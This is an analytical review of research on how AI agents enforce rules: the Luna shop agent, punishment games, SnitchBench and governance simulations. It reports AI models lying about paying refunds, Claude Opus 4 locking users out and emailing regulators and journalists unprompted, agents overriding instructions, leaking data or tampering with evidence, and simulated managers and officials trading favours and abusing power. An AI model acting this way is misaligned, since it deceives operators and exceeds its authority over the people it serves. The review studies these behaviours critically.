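Andon Market, a shop also in San Francisco, is a better example of an enforcement role because it had a written rule and an employee who repeatedly broke it. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open the shop and hire its staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna wrote a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days brought a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

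One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna routinely forgave this until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna eventually recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Star names Luna's model as Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both are far newer than the models in Project Vend.

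Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. One day the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Accounts differ on how much Luna did about the lateness. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and additional training. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs said in an earlier post that Luna and a second agent, which managed a café in Stockholm, had approved all 26 requests for leave and given no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

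The delay in dismissing the employee may not count as under-enforcement, because the handbook allowed dismissal but did not require it. The 11 unrecorded late arrivals are better evidence, because Luna could not apply a rule based on the number of late arrivals without recording them. But Luna had also lost the handbook from its working memory, which may explain its behavior more than leniency does.

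Luna's behaviour after it found the handbook is also ambiguous. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. That could be reluctance to punish, but a member of Andon Labs' staff had to tell Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and a manager who didn't know that might reasonably start with one. The question about the right fit also hinted at the answer Andon Labs had in mind, so a model inclined to please its operator would have ended up recommending dismissal too.

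Andon Labs then replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs did not explain why. In a further test, GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20 percent of runs. GPT-4o had been criticized for sycophancy, so its reluctance fits the approval argument. But it is also an old and comparatively weak model, and The Star reports that weaker models were generally more hesitant. Three runs per model are too few to separate these explanations. A final written warning would also have been a defensible answer.

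When Luna looked for a replacement, an applicant with several warning signs applied. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of the previous employee's conduct, they advised checking references first in 18 of the 21. So models that recommended dismissal when asked to review a bad record could still be very trusting when nobody pointed out a problem. The second situation matters more for an enforcer working alone, because usually nobody will tell it when to look.

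Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, comes close to saying that models are too soft. He said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier, and, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, he blamed Luna's overly lenient management for the shop's losses of nearly $40,000. The losses are weak evidence for that view, because Luna made many other expensive mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. When two visitors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment.

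### Models that avoid the power to punish

Economic games remove many of these complications. Players are told exactly who contributed, so memory and investigation matter less, and researchers can repeat the same situation many times. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would choose to live under a system of punishment at all.

Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. Players then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute, and the software multiplied each institution's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members. Members of the sanctioning institution had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward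 gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The researchers did not tell the models what goal to pursue or how to behave.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Punishment relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
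| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini on its low setting all chose the institution without sanctions more than half of the time. These are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning institution, so more reasoning did not always mean more avoidance. In the human experiment that inspired the design, 92.9 percent of players had joined the sanctioning institution by the final periods, and they punished more than they rewarded, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1.

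Some models avoided the power to punish, and others had it but hardly used it. Both can look lenient, but the models that hardly used it, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, had no free-riders to punish. Each of their groups consisted of copies of the same cooperative model, so the few punishments they gave cannot show how they would have treated a persistent offender. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because only about half of its contributions reached 15 tokens. Its groups had some moderate contributors to punish and spared practically all of them, but the instructions did not make a moderate contribution a violation.

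Self-interest is a simpler explanation than leniency for why some models stayed away from sanctions. In o1-mini's groups, about seven in ten contributions counted as free-riding. A player who intends to contribute nothing has an obvious reason to avoid a setting where others can take away three tokens for each one they spend.

### Mercy or thrift

Punishing also costs the punisher, so a player may decline to do it simply to save money. Suppose all seven players join the sanctioning institution, and six contribute 20 tokens while the seventh contributes nothing. Each token in the pool returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to each player, so the seventh gains about 15.4 by keeping its 20 tokens. If each of the others spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and is worse off than if it had contributed. If it then contributes 20 in the next round, each punisher earns about 4.6 more, having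 spent one token.

Punishing is thus a good investment for the group if it works, but each player would do better still if the others paid for it. In the last round, no future contribution can repay the expense, so a self-interested player has some reason to punish early in the game and none at the end. This kind of leniency comes from the expense of punishing, not from approval of the wrongdoing, and it would disappear in a job where the enforcer pays nothing to impose a sanction.

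In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) measured both generosity and punishment in the same models, which provides a way to tell whether a model that doesn't punish is being merciful or saving money. Each model played several games 100 times. In the public goods game, it chose whether to give its money to a group project. In the punishment games, it could pay to penalise a player who had failed to cooperate with the model or with somebody else.

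| Model | Contributed to the group | Punished as the victim | Punished as an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 79 | 100 |

OpenAI's o1 contributed and punished much less than GPT-4o, which suggests that it was thrifty rather than merciful, since a merciful model should punish rarely but still give generously. Li and Shirado likewise describe o1 as withdrawing from anything that helps others at its own expense. But o1 was not purely selfish, because it paid to punish as an outsider in 59 of 100 trials, and a player who cared only about money would never do that.

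Self-interest does not explain all the results in the table. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed, but as an outsider it paid to punish uncooperative players in every trial. The Gemini reasoning model also kept its own money instead of contributing to the group project, yet it punished most offenders. Across the four model families, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning consistently reduced cooperation but had mixed effects on punishment.

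GPT-4o looks like the most lenient model, at least when it is the victim. It almost always contributed, and it punished people who had wronged it in only 13 trials. This fits its conduct as a manager in Seyedin and colleagues' workplace game, where the manager also loses income to free-riders. But when someone else was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials. Humans did the opposite in Fehr and Fischbacher's sharing game, where victims punished more harshly than outsiders. A moderator or refund agent is usually an outsider, and in that position GPT-4o was one of the strictest models in the table.

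The wrongdoers in these games do not ask for leniency. If approval-trained models are lenient mainly because someone asks them to be, the games leave out the cause, so the argument is neither refuted by GPT-4o's 98 punishments nor supported by o1's restraint. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

### Leniency that self-interest cannot explain

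The objection from self-interest removes most of the support that the games seemed to give the view that models let wrongdoers off, but it does not affect the shops in the same way. Claudius and Seymour Cash had instructions or targets to make money, and every needless refund made those harder to meet. Luna also had a profit target, and recording a late arrival took no money from its own budget. Their generosity worked against their goals, so thrift is a poor explanation for it.

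These cases support a narrower claim than the one in the approval argument. Project Vend shows that some Claude models of 2025 gave in to customers in ways that hurt their own task, but most of those customers had broken no rule. Luna spared a person who had broken one, but it no longer had the rule, and it recommended dismissal once people showed it the record. Neither case involves an enforcer that clearly remembers the rule, has the facts and still lets an actual violator off.

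Newer Claude models also seem able to disappoint customers when profit is the goal. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The company's post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 did not. Its successor, Opus 5, earned a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These results make it harder to believe that training for approval leaves models generally unable to refuse the person they are dealing with, though they do not show that the models punish too much, because the customers were not wrongdoers. Petersson, who found Luna too lenient, has also warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be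 more ruthless and follow goals", according to the article in The Star.

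## The view that models punish too readily

The main evidence that models are too harsh comes from third-party punishment games, in which several models paid to punish strangers far more often than people did. Some models have also reported apparent crimes to the authorities without being asked. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the view outright, describing language models as strict enforcers of fairness norms with a "hyper-fair punitive tendency".

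### Paying to punish a stranger

Liu and colleagues adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's sharing game. Two players earn 30 points together, and Player 1 proposes a split that Player 2 has to accept. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favour. An observer with 10 points then either accepts the split or punishes Player 1. Punishing reduces Player 1's earnings to zero, leaves Player 2's unchanged and costs the observer between 0 and 9 points, as set by the computer. Each observer judged 60 cases, one for every combination of split and cost, with a new pair of players each time.

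The human observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in versions released between January 2024 and May 2025. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it one human participant's profile, including age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. The models may therefore have been predicting what each participant would do rather than deciding as they would in an enforcement role. But the models resembled the participants less without the profiles, so role-play probably doesn't explain why they differed from people.

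All four models punished more often than the people did. The paper reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing, so someone who punishes 20 percent of the time has odds of 0.25. A ratio of 11.7 means that the model's odds were 11.7 times the human odds, for an average split and an average price. It doesn't mean that the model punished 11.7 times as often. If people punished 20 percent of the time, a model with that ratio would punish about 75 percent of the time, or about 3.7 times as often.

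| Model | Odds ratio | Model's rate if people punish 20% of the time | Model's rate if people punish 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 11.7 | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | 90% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9 | 92% | 98% |

The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, which cannot be right. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the regression coefficient, and the ratios reported for the other three models fit this formula. DeepSeek-V3's coefficient is 18.33, which would give a ratio of about 91 million. Coefficients that large usually appear when a group's choices are almost perfectly predictable, and their exact size then means very little. We can safely conclude that DeepSeek-V3 punished much more than people did, but we can't tell how much more.

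Li and Shirado's results also support this view, since several of their models punished almost every offender when acting as outsiders. The result for o3-mini is more surprising, because on its low reasoning setting it mostly avoided the institution with sanctions in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In that game, other players could punish o3-mini in return, whereas no one can punish an observer in the sharing game.

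### A one-point difference

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high through 20:10, as if any unequal split deserved punishment. The models in *Beyond Right and Wrong* showed a similar jump as emotion grew stronger.

A proportionate enforcer imposes heavier penalties for worse violations. In this game, every punishment takes all of Player 1's points, so Player 1 loses 16 points for keeping one more than half and 20 for keeping five more than half. The penalty is therefore 16 times the gain for the smallest violation, but only four times the gain for the largest. An observer could reduce this disproportion by punishing small inequalities less often, as people did.

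Deterrence also requires far less than near-certain punishment. Suppose Player 1 is risk-neutral and expects punishment with probability q. An equal split earns 15 points for certain. A 16:14 split earns 16 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 15 once q exceeds about 6 percent. A 20:10 split earns 20 × (1 − q), which is less than 15 once q exceeds 25 percent. Punishing every unequal split at the same rate can even encourage the worse violation. At a rate of 20 percent, 16:14 earns 12.8 on average and 20:10 earns 16, so Player 1 does best by taking as much as possible.

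However, the game didn't let the models choose a smaller sanction, which is the usual way to be proportionate. In Fehr and Fischbacher's original version, people's punishment rate was also flat, but they spent more to punish worse violations. A model that punished every violation, but punished slight ones lightly, would be close to what the research on certainty and severity recommends. The results therefore show that these models punished even very slight unfairness, but not that they would choose heavy sanctions if lighter ones were available.

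### The price of punishing

People also punished less when it cost them more. *Outraged AI* estimates that someone who punished half the time at one price would punish about 31 percent of the time if the price rose by roughly three points. Price deterred the models less. The measured strength of this effect was 0.29 for people, 0.23 for o3-mini, 0.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive, which suggests that it did not process the trade-off correctly.

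It is unclear how much this matters, because the models had no real stakes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The people had little at stake either (at most 6 yuan for the whole session), but they could at least spend the money. Besides, a moderator normally loses nothing by banning a user, so an enforcer that ignores its own losses may do no harm. It would be more worrying if the models also ignored losses or extra work for others, such as a shop that loses a regular customer or the staff who handle appeals, but punishment in the game has no such effects.

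The paper also argues that models are becoming more human as they develop, because the two reasoning models were closer to people overall than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Four models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend. DeepSeek-R1, the newest, resembled people more than GPT-3.5, the oldest, in how it responded to prices and unfairness. But it was no closer to them in how often it punished, and its odds ratio was higher than GPT-3.5's.

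### How the wording changes the result

Observers in the main experiment, both people and models, rated their feelings on a numerical grid before and after each decision. To test whether this affected their choices, Liu and colleagues reran the models without the ratings and compared the decisions of 76 people with and without them. Rating their feelings roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and for o3-mini, but multiplied them by about 5.5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. Answering a maths question on the same kind of grid did not make people more punitive, so the effect seems to come from the question about feelings.

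These effects are large enough to change the main comparison. After dividing out each model's additional increase, the odds ratio is about 16 for DeepSeek-R1, about 11 for o3-mini, and less than 1 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 might therefore punish less than people do when it isn't asked how it feels. The calculation is rough, because the 76 people judged fewer splits than the main group, and those splits were more unequal. Still, the two reasoning models would remain much harsher than people, and GPT-3.5's ratio of 34.8 seems unlikely to reflect a stable trait of the model.

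A second experiment with nearly the same game gives a more mixed picture. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, compared five models with 54 people. They describe the punishment rates in words and graphs:

| Model | How often it punished | Response to unfairness and price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Most often and most consistently | High for every unequal split, largely regardless of price |
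| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | Close to the human average | Rarely for equal splits, more than people for very unequal ones |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Often | Differed less by unfairness or price |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rarely | Little response to either |

Both experiments found DeepSeek-V3 very strict, but GPT-3.5 punished far more than people in one and about as much as people in the other. Both asked for ratings of feelings, so that can't explain the difference, but they used different profiles, instructions and human participants, any of which could. The experiments are not fully independent, since two researchers worked on both. Qwen-2.5's leniency also counts against a general claim that models punish too much, although a model this small may have failed to follow the game.

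The instructions in the second experiment may also have encouraged the models to treat every unequal split alike. They describe the observer as a judge, giving Player 2 exactly $15 as possibly fair, and other splits as "not absolutely fair". A model that punishes a 16:14 split may be following a hint about which splits are unfair. Models that enforce rules outside experiments also get those rules from instructions, so a moderation policy that describes minor and serious violations in the same terms could make a model equally strict about both.

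### Punishing the players who gave most

An enforcer can also punish the wrong person. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this in a four-player public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. After each round, the players saw one another's contributions and could anonymously assign each other player up to ten punishment points, paying one token per point.

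Teo then measured how much a player's punishment changed with each additional token the player had contributed. For a sensible enforcer, this change would be negative, because players who give more should be punished less.

| Parameters | All rounds | First round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
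| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the smaller models punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest clearly leaned towards punishing low contributors. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for being punished. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behavior, because punishment received in one round hardly predicted punishment given in the next, and at two model sizes the pattern was already strong in the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge.

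The paper suggests that the small models reacted to whichever contributor stood out most, but they may have just misread the instructions. The instructions list each player's contribution and then ask for a number next to each player's letter, so a weak model that partly copied the contributions would "punish" the most generous players without intending to. If so, the result reflects how the models read instructions more than their attitudes to wrongdoing.

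The software that read the models' answers sometimes found no number and recorded a zero, so the punishment totals may be too low. Teo argues that this affects the measured amount of punishment more than the measured choice of target. That is reasonable if the failures were random, since random zeros would weaken a pattern without reversing it. But the choice of target also changed with model size and the wording of the instructions, and Teo treats it as a secondary finding that other researchers should try to repeat. Even the largest of these models is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the improvement at 32 billion parameters is some reason to expect stronger models to choose their targets better.

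### Reporting wrongdoers to the authorities

Other evidence comes from models that acted against apparent wrongdoers without having authority to punish anyone. In 2025 Anthropic described such cases in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on safety tests published with the models. When Opus 4 had access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

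In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company and received a simple, loosely related question. It found documents showing that managers planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial and destroy the original data. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, and copied the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. The model did all of this in a single turn, so the user had no chance to intervene.

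Anthropic thought such reports might be appropriate in principle but warned that they could be wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A wrong report could lead to an investigation of innocent people. The tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because the fictional managers really were guilty and the evidence against them was overwhelming. Measuring the false sanction rate would require similar documents with an innocent explanation, such as a memo showing that the company had already told the regulator about the missing events.

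Other companies' models behaved similarly. Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench, which gives models incriminating company documents, an email tool and a logging tool. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that models instructed to act boldly contacted the government in 77.8 percent of runs and the media in 18.9 percent. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash contacted the government every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 80 percent of runs, Qwen 3 32B in about 45 percent and OpenAI's o4-mini in just over 25 percent. Opus 4 contacted the media most often, in 80 percent of runs.

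SnitchBench counts only contact with outsiders, so a low score doesn't mean a model ignored the crime. When Willison ran a version of the test, o4-mini sent its concerns to the company's own compliance and legal departments. That is arguably the best response for an internal auditing agent, because it leaves the decision with people who have the authority to make it and can check the facts. When given the same documents, DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the regulator, ProPublica and the *Wall Street Journal*.

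### How much the prompt explains

The instructions in SnitchBench come close to asking the model to report wrongdoing. They tell it to act boldly in service of its values, including public welfare, and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures, and they say that nobody will monitor its outputs. Willison argues that the instruction to act boldly explains the whole result, since a capable model with that instruction, proof of a crime and an email tool will do roughly what it has been told. On this account the model is obedient rather than punitive, and a company could avoid the behaviour by leaving that instruction out.

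Anthropic largely supports this account. It says Opus 4 blew the whistle only in tests that combined unusually broad tool access with special instructions to take initiative. But the instruction can't explain everything, because models given the same one contacted the government at rates between about 25 and 100 percent. Opus 4 also took similar, if less extreme, steps when the instructions were subtler. The prompt seems to enable this behavior, and the model's training affects how far it goes.

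Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 with Opus 4, 45 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 with Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than reporting wrongdoing, and another model designed the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the 14 percent for Opus 4 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. Sonnet 4 had the lowest count of the four but still contacted the government in every SnitchBench run, so its restraint in Anthropic's test poorly predicted what it would do with a bolder prompt.

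A newer benchmark, *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs*, covers 128 scenarios in which an agent with only a routine job, such as internal logging, comes across confidential documents that suggest harm to the public. Freely downloadable models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7 percent of cases. This figure combines whistleblowing with leaking data and tampering with evidence, so it isn't a rate of reporting alone. It does suggest that some models act on their own judgment of wrongdoing even when their assigned task is much narrower.

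The same model can also respond differently to the same case. *Why did my model do that?* describes a model that was asked to improve a company's email to investors and found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to surveil and target a population. The model sometimes added the concerns to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes only improved the text. Researchers could measure the size of the prompt's effect by changing only the instruction and keeping the documents and tools the same. SnitchBench's figures for the bold prompt don't provide that comparison.

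### People who can answer back

The main objection to this view is that punishing an anonymous player once is very different from governing people. Player 1 can't explain that the split was a mistake, or that Player 2 did less of the work. The observer can't ask a question, issue a warning or impose a small fine, and will never meet Player 1 again. A model that takes all of a stranger's points might behave differently towards a customer who apologises or a colleague it has to keep working with.

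Defenders of the view can reply that much real enforcement resembles the game. A system that removes posts usually decides without talking to the person who wrote them, who can object only after losing the post or the account. The observer in the game also has no selfish reason to punish, since it gains nothing and can't earn a reputation for toughness. Its punishments are therefore better evidence of what the model treats as deserving punishment than the model's conduct in a shop, where it also has a profit target and customers to please.

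The reply is convincing for moderation and other work where the enforcer sees a case file and never meets the person, but much less so for refund desks and managers. Both views could be true of the same model if it is strict with people it never hears from and lenient with those who talk to it. GPT-4o partly fits this description, since it was strict as an outsider and restrained as a manager, but the two roles also differed in ways other than conversation.

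The reply also doesn't make the exact figures reliable. If a question about feelings can multiply a model's odds of punishing by more than five, a real moderation prompt could plausibly shift those odds as much in either direction. The games are a good reason to check a model for excessive strictness before giving it the power to ban people, but the check has to use the instructions, evidence and range of penalties the model will have on the job.

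## The view that the institution and the model decide

On this view, enforcement depends on which model holds the role and on the institution around it, such as the enforcer's powers, who can see its decisions, and who chooses and pays it. In Li and Shirado's games, GPT-4o punished far more often as an outsider than as the victim. In SnitchBench, models given the same instructions to act boldly reported wrongdoing at very different rates. Anyone who thinks that models generally spare wrongdoers, or generally punish them too much, has to explain both differences.

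Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which models hold an office. These simulations vary the institution far more than the shops and the simple games did, but many measure cooperation or corruption instead of punishment.

### Six managers

The Hierarchical Game, a workplace game by Seyedin and colleagues, comes closest to testing enforcement. The manager has ten tokens for punishment and ten for rewards, and each token spent on a reward gives the recipient three. A game lasts 20 rounds. The agents may have a permanent manager, elect one every five rounds, or take turns in the role. In the main tests, all five agents ran on the same model.

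The models managed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered favours in return for votes and warned that free-riders would face consequences. It was the only model to make such threats in private messages, though it made just 13 across all the experiments, always while campaigning for the post. Grok 3 relied on punishment and sent almost no private messages. GPT-4o sent many friendly private messages but rarely used its budgets.

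Seyedin and colleagues ranked the managers by how much their groups earned:

| Model | Rounds with any contribution, no manager | Average contribution, no manager | Gain per agent, permanent manager | Gain per agent, elected manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 340 | 334 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 330 | 310 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 323 | 328 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 310 | 296 |
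| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 279 | 270 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 | 227 | 230 |

Claude and GPT-4o behaved almost identically as ordinary players, yet Claude's groups earned the most and GPT-4o's came fifth. Grok mostly free-rode when nobody managed it, but its groups did nearly as well as Claude's under a permanent manager. A model's cooperation as a player therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how it manages.

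However, a group's earnings do not measure how strictly its manager enforces the rules. If everyone contributes everything, each agent gains 12 tokens per round, or 240 over the game. All the groups except Qwen's gained more than that, so rewards probably made up much of the difference. A token spent on a reward leaves the group two tokens richer, while a token spent on punishment leaves it four tokens poorer, unless the punishment changes someone's behaviour. So a manager that spent its whole reward budget and never punished anyone could rank above one that punished every free-rider. The ranking shows that the models differ as managers, but it does not show which are lenient.

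### Is GPT-4o a lenient manager?

GPT-4o had few free-riders to punish, as in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, because models from its own family contributed something in 99.7 percent of cases even without a manager.

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, which makes the figure of 99.7 percent less impressive. GPT-4o contributed only about half of its tokens on average. Without a manager, its average stayed at about ten tokens even when the agents could talk, whereas Claude's doubled to 20. A stricter manager might have punished GPT-4o's workers for holding back half of their tokens, though no rule required them to contribute more.

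A better test is to give GPT-4o workers who do free-ride. Seyedin and colleagues placed permanent managers from three families over four Qwen workers, whose family contributed nothing when left alone:

| Manager | Worker rounds with any contribution | Average contribution | Punishments recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 95.0% | 19.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 18.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 13.4 | 0 |

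Each pairing had two games, in which workers made a total of 160 decisions. Based on the percentages, about 14 contributions of zero went unpunished under GPT-4o, 12 under Claude and eight under Grok. If that makes GPT-4o lenient, then Claude is lenient too, and so is Grok, which supposedly relies on punishment. The workers did contribute less under GPT-4o, but punishment cannot explain the difference, because nobody imposed any.

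The recorded zeros may also be wrong. The same table lists no rewards for any pairing, yet it lists a gain of 1,520 tokens for a group with a Claude manager and Grok workers. Five agents who contribute everything for 20 rounds gain only 1,200. Either the managers gave rewards that the table omits, in which case it may omit punishments too, or the researchers calculated the gain in some other way.

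Two games per pairing would be a small sample even with perfect records, and Seyedin and colleagues don't estimate how much results vary. The variation seems to be large, because they ran groups with no manager and no communication in two experiments and got very different results. Gemini contributed in 96 percent of cases in one experiment and 55.5 percent in the other, while DeepSeek contributed in 64 and 97 percent, respectively. A gap of five or six tokens between managers could easily be due to chance.

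Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' model, not the manager's, determines whether a group cooperates. But Qwen workers contributed in only 56 to 76 percent of cases when Qwen managed them, compared with at least 91 percent under managers from the other three families. So the manager seems to matter too, although the experiment doesn't show what the better managers did differently. On this evidence, GPT-4o does show restraint, but the cause is still unknown.

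### Talk, pay and secrecy

Conversation had the largest effect of any institution in the Hierarchical Game. Seyedin and colleagues emphasise that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 percent to 100 percent once a manager could punish it. But the groups with a manager could also talk, unlike the groups that cooperated 16 percent of the time. When Grok's groups could talk but had no manager, they already cooperated in 95 percent of cases, so adding the manager accounts for at most the last five points.

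A salary led more models to offer private deals, but the size of the increase varied widely by model. Claude's rate rose from 20.0 to 23.8 deals per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Qwen's rose from 12.0 to 26.0. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered none without a salary, and 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 with one. GPT-4o offered none in either case.

Such deals could lead to selective leniency, since a manager who owes its post to certain workers has a reason not to punish them. Seyedin and colleagues do not report whether managers spared their supporters, but they found that agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. A worker who traded a vote for protection would therefore often not have received it.

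Elections put little pressure on the managers. Groups running on a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in four of 48. Seyedin and colleagues explain that the challengers split the opposing votes, which let the incumbent win with a minority of the vote. A manager can therefore punish its constituents with little risk of losing office, so the game is a poor test of whether needing votes makes an enforcer lenient.

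Secret punishment made some models less honest as workers. When everyone could see punishments, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about how much they would contribute. When targets learned only that they had lost tokens, and nobody else learned anything, the three models broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises. Few promises were broken even then, since five agents can send at most 500 public messages in five games, and 2.4 percent of 500 is 12. Qwen broke about 21 percent of its promises in either case. This difference between Qwen and the other models is the kind of interaction between institution and model that this view predicts.

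### Officials who abuse their power

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) state most plainly that institutions matter more than models. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, they gave agents the roles of government bodies such as a treasury, a parliament and a court. They conclude that, among models that do not already fail nearly every time, the structure of government is "a stronger driver of corruption-related outcomes than model identity".

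They tested three simplified structures that are not meant to represent real countries. The "communist" one concentrates power in a central executive and a planning authority. The "socialist" one has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for labour organisations and cooperatives. The "federal" one, based on the United States, separates the branches of government and includes an audit office. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, then scored 28,112 transcript segments for abuse of power. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment met the thresholds for both severity and the judge's confidence.

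| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-5-mini and Claude, institutional structure seems to matter more than the choice of model. Changing the structure moved Claude's failure rate by as much as 70 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by as much as 57.5, while the two models never differed by more than 47.5 points under the same structure. When the Qwen models other than Qwen3.5-4B are included, the average failure rate varies more across models (43 to 100 percent) than across structures (62 to 87 percent), so a government would have good reason to care whether it used Claude or a small Qwen model.

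Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge Qwen3.5-4B as the exception, because it reached 100 percent under every structure, even on their measure of severe corruption. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm weak constraints. This explanation is doubtful, since the larger Qwen3.5-9B committed severe corruption in only half of its runs under the socialist structure, and Claude and GPT-5-mini, which are more capable than Qwen3.5-4B, failed less often. Something specific to Qwen3.5-4B, such as how it responded to these prompts, could also be responsible.

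The samples are small, at eight to 12 runs per combination. Claude failed in one of ten socialist runs and eight of ten federal runs. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these failure rates, 0.3 to 44.5 percent and 44.4 to 97.5 percent, just overlap. The structures also differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot show which feature reduced corruption. The political labels probably do not explain the failures, because GPT-5-mini behaved broadly the same when the researchers removed the labels.

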